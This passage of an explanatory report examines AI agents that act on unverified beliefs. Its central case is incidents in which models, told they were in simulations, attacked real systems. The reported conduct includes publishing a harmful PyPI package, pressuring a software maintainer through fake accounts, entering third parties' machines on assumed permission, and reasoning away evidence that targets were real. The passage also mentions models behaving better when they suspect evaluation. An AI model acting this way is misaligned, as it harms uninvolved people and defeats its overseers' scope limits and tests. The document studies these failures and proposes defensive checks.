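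According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam could require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This information is valuable because knowing that the power is out across an area can help settle thousands of separate requests. It would not help with a junction that is unclear for another reason, such as a police officer directing traffic.

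Waymo attributes the congestion mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights. Its account supports the claim that confirmation requests made the congestion worse in some places, but it doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times needed to estimate how much worse.

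## Mistaking a real environment for a simulation

Suppose the grower tries out the agent on a simulated greenhouse before giving it the real one. Opening the simulated vent on a frosty night kills no seedlings, so the grower might encourage the agent to experiment. If somebody later connects the real vent but leaves "this is a simulation" in the prompt, the agent may read the thermometer correctly and still misjudge how much harm its mistakes will do, because it has not verified whether the greenhouse is real.

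### Three incidents in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes language models that mistook real computer networks for simulated ones. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on a made-up company's computers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. But the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environment.

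Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Each incident involved a different model, and the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. In all four runs, it eventually wrote that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

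Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the computers as a sign of staging. When 15 outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were a scripted part of the simulation.

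The third, an unreleased research model, also treated the real machines it reached as part of the exercise. Later it noticed that one of them belonged to a company unconnected to the test, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had acted on a false belief from the prompt. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

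### The revised explanation

Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its diagnosis. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 9 September, adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also looked for the flag elsewhere and got into a third party's machine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

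Anthropic now thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It attributed the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did.

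To test what had influenced the models, the company cut transcripts at chosen points, changed something in them, and let the models continue from there many times. The table shows how often the models went on acting against the real systems.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing an established company | 67% |
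| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the same route |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

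Opus 4.7 left a different condition unverified from the other two models. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, so further proof that the company was real made no difference. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, the model admitted every time that it had none. It had inferred that it had permission because it could reach the system, much as a greenhouse agent might assume it is allowed to operate a neighbour's vent because the command works.

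The replays also weaken the encouraging part of the July account. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance. But the chances may not be independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that in that case the model might have continued indefinitely.

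### False belief or readiness to go on

If a false belief fully explained the incidents, the models should have stopped as evidence convinced them that the targets were real. If the models would have continued regardless of what they believed, even a plain statement that the target was real should have made no difference. The results for Mythos 5 don't fully fit either explanation.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real internet and 88% of replays with them. Its actions barely changed, so doubt alone was not enough to stop it. In one replay it wrote that the registry looked real "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless". The unambiguous line, which removed the doubt, always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked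 for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic showed the tool results to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% as signs of the real internet. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies were asked a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and often didn't discuss whether a result was real. The original model also had good reason to lean towards a simulation, because Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access.

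The change in Mythos 5's answers over the run is better evidence, because that prompt stayed the same. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Meanwhile, it had received more evidence that the internet was real, which should have made an unbiased reader more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

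The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. A mistake about its surroundings would not by itself explain this difference.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the output of a tool that translates activations into sentences described the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak support.

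A false belief explains more of the research model's behaviour. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and some of its evidence pointed to a replica. But it misread much of the rest, labelling 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% as real. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it had continued partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

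The evidence favours Anthropic's second account over its first. The false statement in the prompt explains why the models initially treated real systems as simulated, but not why Mythos 5 became more certain that they were simulated as evidence to the contrary grew.

### Another test, with internet access switched on

A misconfigured connection does not explain a separate incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own security exercises with Mythos 5 and other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure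 its maintainer, who refused the code.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 reasoned that the project's maintainers were part of the simulation, but described other people in the same conversation as real. Anthropic then edited the model's notes at a point before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people. This cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. By then, the model was treating the plan as already justified in its own progress notes.

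*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's independent experiments, in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. This is the clearest evidence against the false-belief explanation, because the model's answer and its action conflict in the same situation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that AISI repeatedly edited a summary of the model's progress to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks.

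That result seems to conflict with Anthropic's fall from 83% to 13%. One possible reason is that AISI's summary described what the model had already done, while Anthropic's successful warning came before the attack began. The wording may also have mattered, as it did for Mythos 5 in the PyPI replays.

According to The Indian Express, AISI also found that the model's faulty justifications always pointed towards a simulation, never a real target. The model could show the same pattern if it honestly and strongly expected to be in a test, so this is weaker evidence than the conflict between its answers and its actions.

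### Critics and the METR investigation

Some critics object to putting so much weight on the models' reasoning. BTW Media argues that the common defect in the July incidents was that the test environments allowed outside access but had no independent system to decide whether each destination and action was authorised. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on noze's company blog, similarly calls each of the shared test conditions a design decision. A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's prompt, which told the models not to give up if their first approach failed.

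These criticisms are compatible with the September diagnosis. Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents. But isolation would only have contained the models' behaviour without changing it, and an agent that runs a greenhouse can't be isolated because it has to be connected to the vent. The line in AISI's prompt does make it harder to tell how much of the model's persistence came from its instructions.

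Most of the replay figures come from Anthropic, which built the models. Language models also graded many of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all their judgements by hand. It has therefore commissioned an investigation from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR has access to the transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement, which Anthropic had signed by 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

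METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the report as separate from the investigation of the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an investigation should establish, including how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it would have done worse under other conditions, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular parts of its training.

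### Why realism is weak evidence

Anthropic's July account contains one point in the models' defence. Test builders include realistic details to learn what a model could do to real systems, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real.

Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to being on the real internet and then finds a convincing company website. It would see such a site 99% of the time on the real internet and 90% of the time in a well-built test. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real setting becomes

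$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 5.5\%.$$

Finding additional convincing websites adds little evidence, because a builder who can make one can usually make several. To learn more, the agent needs an observation that a test would rarely produce. If an observation appeared 95% of the time on the real internet and 5% of the time in tests, seeing it would raise the probability that the agent is on the real internet from 5% to 50%.

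Apparent flaws are also weak evidence that a setting is fake. The research model treated a missing public storage folder and suspiciously fast replies as evidence of a replica, but real services also lose files and have unusual network connections. Mythos 5's argument from the date is worse. In a run that takes place in 2026, a real system would also show 2026, so the date counts against a real setting only if the model assumes that it is still an earlier year. A model that infers the current year from old training data can easily make this mistake. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025.

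Models may also start with a strong expectation of being in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and during training this expectation is usually correct. The company suspects that training in these environments biases models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

The same uncertainty affects tests of newer models. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the setting was fake. The rates may therefore overstate how often the models would harm people they believed were real.

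Simulations could understate the harm a model would do in a real environment, because a model that suspects it is being graded may behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A lower rate of harm in a simulation can't settle this, because both explanations predict it.

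### How confident an agent would have to be

An agent does not need to settle whether its setting is real before it can decide to stop. Suppose that going on gains 10 if the setting is a simulation and loses 1,000 if it is real, while stopping gains and loses nothing. At 95% confidence in a simulation, the expected result of going on is

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = -40.5.$$

The agent should therefore stop, even though it is probably in a simulation. If $q$ is its confidence that it is in one, continuing is worthwhile only when $10q > 1{,}000(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above 1,000/1,010, just over 99%. The reasoning is the same as for the vent, but applied to whether the setting is real.

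Mythos 5 gave figures close to these. At action 81, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite that risk, the model called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. With the gains and losses above, continuing still has an expected loss of 10.2 at a 2% risk and 0.1 at a 1% risk. Without any new evidence about its target, the model had lowered its estimate to about the break-even level.

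An agent that reaches something that looks like the internet, after being told it had no access, should estimate its risk from other runs in which that happened. There are far fewer of those than the 141,006 runs reviewed, six of which involved real targets. A rate based on all the runs would be about 0.004%, which would make the expected loss only 0.04, far less than the gain of 10. But that rate ignores what the agent has seen, and BTW Media warns against using the number of reviewed runs as the basis for a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and date.

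### Acting as if the setting were real

Under a simpler rule that avoids these estimates, the agent would act as if the setting were real unless it had verified that it was in a simulation. It could still reason about certificates and dates, but no conclusion it drew from them would permit actions that would be wrong on the real internet.

The rule would probably have stopped Mythos 5, which had already written that publishing the package on the real registry would not be acceptable. It would also have applied to the research model. When Anthropic asked that model whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated, an argument the rule excludes.

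The rule would have changed little for the other two models. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real and continued because it assumed it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. To cover these models, the rule would also have to require actual permission from somebody with authority.

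Following the rule could make tests less informative about what a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out whether they could be misused for cyberattacks. A model that refused to attack anything, even in a sealed test, might look harmless until someone found a way around its refusals.

On the other hand, the rule would make tests of a model's conduct more informative. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks the setting is real, its behaviour in a simulation better predicts what it will do outside one. Breaking the rule can also disrupt testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that after the incidents Anthropic paused some external security evaluations and withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's testing before release.

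Much of the conflict disappears if the rule allows attacks on systems the tester has named and has the right to offer. Human security testers work this way on real networks, with the owner's consent, and don't need to believe the network is fake. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the systems in scope. The company thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

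However, a statement of scope may not stay effective for a whole run. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

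## Training and system design that reduce unfounded action

Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, so a prompt instruction is a weak safeguard on long runs. Developers can also change the model's training or build checks into the harness. Training matters first because the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

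Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such answers partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$, which is never less than the zero for "I don't know".

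Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would be right a quarter of the time if they guessed at the other 40. The model that guesses scores 70, and the one that says it doesn't know scores 60. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still give a higher score to a passable answer with invented details.

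*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same incentive in tests of agents. AgentBench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record's number correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. The paper also cites an observation from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents, that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. Rewarding inaction whether or not it is appropriate would be no better. In another study the paper cites, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on a benchmark, more than GPT-4o.

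Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of an answer is better than zero when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) Answering then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 for a model that is 80% sure, and −0.2 for one that is 70% sure. In the example with 100 questions, the model that guesses would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the other would still score 60.

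The decision about the vent has the same form. Using the earlier figures, the loss from opening it wrongly is 2.5 times the gain from opening it rightly, so the penalty is 2.5 and the threshold is about 71%, as before.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question, because no single model can be best if it has to guess the penalty for mistakes. Testers could also raise the threshold and check whether the model withholds more answers. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm differs between applications.

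Their argument shows that the incentive exists, but they did not retrain a model under the new scoring to see how much its behaviour changed. GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure, made fewer false claims than o3, which gives some support. In a version of the paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that the problem persists in the most advanced models despite search tools and other remedies.

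A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, the model still scores at least as well by guessing as by saying it doesn't know. An agent with a broken thermometer would have the same incentive to guess the temperature. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that some questions will remain unanswerable no matter how well a model searches or reasons, but points out that the model can still abstain.

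Penalties for errors can only teach a model to act according to its own confidence. If a false reading makes an agent 95% sure that the greenhouse is hot, the agent will pass a 75% threshold and still be wrong.

### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason in writing before they answer made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. The scoring argument may explain this, because reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer, so a model earns no reward for recognising that a question has no answer.

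Later results are mixed. GPT-5 abstained somewhat more often than o3 on the same benchmark, and Qwen3-235B skipped necessary tools less often with reasoning than without it. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was worse than its predecessor at holding back. None of these results repeats the original comparison between a model and a version of it with added reasoning training, so they neither confirm nor overturn the finding.

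### Training a model to look things up

Some training methods target the decision to use a tool. The simplest of these reward the whole run if the final answer is right, which also reinforces any pointless searches in it. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses a method called CARL, which divides a run into segments and credits each one separately. In each segment, the model writes a search or calculation, extracts what it needs from the result, or gives its final answer.

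At each boundary between segments, a part of the network called the critic estimates the probability $V$ that the final answer will be right. A segment's credit is the change in $V$ from its start to its end. For the last segment, the credit is $R - V$, where $R$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not.

Suppose $V$ starts at 0.30. A search finds the right page and raises $V$ to 0.70. The model then copies the wrong number, which lowers $V$ to 0.40, and the final answer is wrong. The credits are +0.40, −0.30 and −0.40, so training reinforces the search and discourages the copying error. A single penalty for the whole run would have discouraged both. On a question the model can already answer, $V$ is high from the start and a search changes it little, so training does less to encourage searching.

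Kumar and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They then counted how often each version confidently gave a wrong answer on 200 questions that the original model had got wrong in all five attempts without tools.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Original model, tools optional | 41% | 50% |
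| Search-R1, an earlier training method | 24% | 32% |
| CARL | 9% | 14% |

The fall from 62% to 9% includes the benefit of having a search tool at all. The rate was 24% for Search-R1, which also had one, and 9% for CARL. The larger CARL model also made fewer unnecessary calls. It used a tool on 39% of the questions the original model could answer from memory, compared with 83% for Search-R1, and still used one on 98% of the questions the original couldn't answer.

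These results do not show how CARL would handle a changing value, such as the current temperature of a greenhouse. The questions had fixed answers, and for most of them the search tool used a copy of Wikipedia from January 2021. The critic learned which facts were in the model's weights, but the current temperature of a greenhouse is never among those facts.

When every search came back empty, the larger model's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory fell only from 85.5% to 83.0%, because it used what it remembered. This is useful for questions about history, but it suggests a risk for agents that act on current conditions. An agent that did the same when its thermometer returned nothing would supply a typical summer temperature instead of a measurement.

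CARL's reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. CARL reduced invented answers by getting the model to search, but when the search failed, "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer.

### What developers ask of their models in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Training that scores answers only as right or wrong cannot teach this order, because the last three outcomes all score zero.

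In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to acknowledge when it lacks knowledge. For agents, Anthropic advises special caution before destructive actions and says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. It also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider the stakes if it were real.

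Mythos 5 reasoned itself into that kind of conclusion before it published its package, so a written norm does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Even perfect obedience would not prevent every error, because an agent can follow both documents and still open the vent on a false reading it has no reason to doubt.

### Labelling every reading

The harness can make some of these judgements easier for the model. Instead of passing on a bare number, it can attach a time, a source and a status to every result, including a failed one:

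| Field | Thermometer works | Thermometer doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 31.4 °C | None |
| Time of measurement | 14:02 | None |
| Source | Inside thermometer, north wall | Inside thermometer, north wall |
| Status | Reading received | No reading: device did not answer |

Several earlier results support this design. GPT-5.1 changed its answers when a sentence stated that an image was missing, and agents stopped treating a past appointment as upcoming when the harness reported that it had passed. In the greenhouse, the harness could also check the age of each reading and replace any older than ten minutes with "no reading". At the crossing rate assumed earlier, a reading that was correct when taken would then have at least a 92% chance of still holding.

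A harness can go further and make a missing value unusable. Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, did this in an entry for CAR-bench, the car-assistant benchmark. The model acts by writing short programs. If a tool returns "unknown", the harness converts the word into a special value. The program can store this value, but it stops if it tries to use the value in a meaningful operation, and the assistant tells the driver that the information is missing. A greenhouse program that compared such a value with 30 °C would stop before opening the vent.

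Labels are reliable only when the device that supplies them is working properly. Some devices keep sending their last value after the probe fails. If the harness stamps each message with its time of arrival, the old reading will look new. A thermometer stuck at 21 °C will then produce a complete record with a current time, the correct source and the status "reading received".

### A checkpoint between the agent and its tools

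Agents often ignore labelled readings, so the harness can hold back an action until certain conditions are met. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a checkpoint that runs whenever the agent calls a tool. Ordinary code first confirms that the call contains every required detail. If a manager asks for a bonus for "Sarah" and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent has to ask which one.

The checkpoint can also read a system's state up to five times, half a second apart, for example to confirm that a restarted server is running. Finally, a separate GPT-4o model judges from the conversation whether the user has approved the action. If a condition is missing, the harness blocks the call and records why. The agent then asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check, or hands the decision to a person.

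Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checkpoint with seven models in 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and servers. The agent should hold back in the 120 hazardous scenarios, while in the 24 safe ones the user has given clear approval. They compared the checkpoint with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that asked the agent to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive operations. For five of the models, the table shows how often, in percent, the system held back in hazardous scenarios and did what the user wanted in safe ones.

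| Model | Ordinary prompt: hazardous / safe | Cautious prompt: hazardous / safe | Checkpoint: hazardous / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 approved actions, down from 19. It kept asking for a confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint appears to solve this, but in the checkpoint runs the prompt also told the agent to proceed without asking again if the user had already confirmed. That instruction alone might have restored much of the lost usefulness, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not test it separately.

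The ordinary prompt included instructions to proceed efficiently and not to delay, which may have made the baseline worse than usual. The 144 scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because they consist of 24 human-written cases and rewordings of them. If every case had five rewordings, the 24 safe scenarios come from only four cases.

No model held back in more than 91% of the hazardous scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the rest to runs in which the agent declined on its own without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran. If they are right, those runs did no harm, but the log does not record why the agent stopped.

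The check for approval can catch actions the user didn't approve, which better sensors cannot. It might have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which had only assumed it was allowed to attack. But the guard is a language model and can misjudge what the user approved. And rereading the state doesn't help if the instrument is stuck.

### Code and stored advice in the car assistant

The organisers of a 2026 competition based on CAR-bench tested each entry three times on each of 30 hidden tasks. The developers of three entries moved rules out of the prompt.

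Matveev's entry enforces a rule in code whenever the facts alone determine whether it applies. For example, one policy requires the driver's confirmation before a window opens beyond 25% while the air conditioning is on. The window tool enforces this policy, so compliance doesn't depend on the model. The model still interprets what the driver wants.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) uses a language model to translate the written policies into rules that a program can apply. Twenty-five checks in code then review every action the assistant drafts. If the assistant drafts a command to switch on the air conditioning, one check holds the command until the assistant has read the window positions, because the policy requires it to close any window more than 20% open. Another check rejects the reply "I have closed all windows" if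 no command to close them exists.

*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision with the model and improves the advice it receives. A second agent compares successful and failed runs and writes short guides to specific operations, such as controlling the lights. At every turn, the assistant selects the guides that apply. When a driver asked for the headlights in the dark, the unaided model switched on the low beams without checking their state. With the guides, it first checked the lights, found the low beams already on, and asked whether the driver wanted the high beams.

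The table gives the percentage of hidden tasks that each entry passed.

| Approach | Model | All three attempts: baseline | All three attempts: entry | At least one attempt: baseline | At least one attempt: entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the tools | gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 60 | 43 | 67 |
| Stored guides | GPT-5.6-Sol | 50 | 70 | 67 | 83 |
| Checks on each draft | Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 53 | 67 | 80 |

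The 3-point gain in the last row is one task out of 30. It may also reflect a difference between models, because Bouchekir and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for their own entry, while their baseline has the same scores as the one Wu and colleagues report for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Rules in code mainly made the assistant more consistent. Matveev's entry and the runner-up in its track each succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, but Matveev's entry passed 60% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 50% for the runner-up. The runner-up solved more tasks at least once, and Matveev suspects that enforcing one path also prevents some lucky recoveries. Matveev's harness again passed 60% of tasks on all three attempts when run with the stronger GPT-5.5.

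The results for each task type come from different sets, and only Wu and colleagues report a baseline for each type. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed on all three attempts.

| Approach and model | Ordinary | Part removed | Ambiguous | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guides, GPT-5.5 | About 67 | 74 | 39 | Public |
| Stored guides, GPT-5.5 | 94–95 | 94–95 | 95 | Public |
| Rules in the tools, gpt-oss-120b | 78 | 96 | 88 | Public |
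| Checks on each draft, Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 70 | 40 | Hidden |

The guides raised the score by 55 points on ambiguous tasks, about 21 on tasks with a missing part, and 27 or 28 on ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues had developed the guides on these same public tasks, so although they removed memorised answers, the figures probably overstate what the guides would add elsewhere. The 20-point gain on the hidden tasks is better evidence, but the organisers did not break down this entry's results by task type.

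Both entries that rely on code did best when a part was missing. A program can easily check whether a tool exists or an earlier result contained a particular identifier. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can also confirm that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Their checks used about 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline.

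Their check for a prior reading has another weakness, because it tests only whether the assistant has *ever* made the observation. The software then works out how the assistant's own later commands would have changed the state. This is reasonable for car windows, which rarely move unless someone moves them. But a greenhouse warms and cools by itself, so a temperature read at eleven would still satisfy the check at four, even if the temperature had since changed. An age limit on readings would fix this.

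A different weakness of stored guides is that the model can disregard them, as it can any other text. They also cannot show that a reading is false. If the light sensor had wrongly reported that the low beams were on, the guide would have led the assistant to offer the high beams to a driver with no lights on.

### Limits in the device itself

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate physical equipment such as microscopes and robotic arms. A software driver gives each device simple read and write commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that its code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver turns this description into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which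 safety limits the system will enforce.

For the greenhouse, the file could list the thermometer, its location, the vent's range of movement, and a rule that the vent may open no more than 10% between November and March. This limit is valuable because it applies whatever the agent believes. An agent that mistakes a real greenhouse for a simulation still could not open the vent more than 10% in January.

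The preview's early results come from Anthropic and its partners. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, reports that an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. When foam caused errors in Genentech's work with protein samples, Claude treated them as software bugs, and researchers had to lead it to recognise a physical problem. A limit on the device's movements would not have corrected this misdiagnosis.

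Anthropic says that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning still requires expert oversight, and that the standard does not yet work with devices that lack a programming interface. It is still developing safety tests with its partners. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how a driver would mark a reading as old or report that no reading exists, so a developer may have to add those labels separately.

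An agent can also combine commands into a script that operates the devices without further reasoning from the model. This suits a laser that needs constant correction. But a script that assumes the thermometer works will keep acting on its readings after the thermometer fails, unless the script includes a check.

### A false reading that passes every check

Suppose the grower installs all of these remedies, and on a cold, bright February day the probe hangs in the sun and shows 34 °C while the air is at 27 °C. The agent checks the thermometer, as trained. The reading is seconds old, is labeled with its source and is plausible for a greenhouse. The agent is 95% sure that the condition holds, and the checkpoint finds a current reading and the grower's approval, so the vent opens.

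As the other remedies improve, cases like this will make up a larger share of the remaining failures. In a hypothetical year without checks, an agent opens the vent wrongly 85 times: 50 times with no reading, 30 with an old one and 5 with a false one. If checks prevent 90% of the mistakes in the first two groups, 13 mistakes remain, and false readings account for 38% of them, up from 6%. These mistakes are also the hardest to find afterwards, because the agent's logged actions are all correct.

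Catching these errors requires evidence that doesn't share the fault, such as a thermometer in the shade. Without such evidence, the system can still reduce the damage. With the winter limit in place, the vent opens by 10% instead of fully, and the seedlings may survive until the grower notices. The same limit would keep the vent nearly shut if the heating got stuck on and the greenhouse really reached 34 °C, so the grower has to decide in advance whether chilling or overheating the seedlings would be worse.
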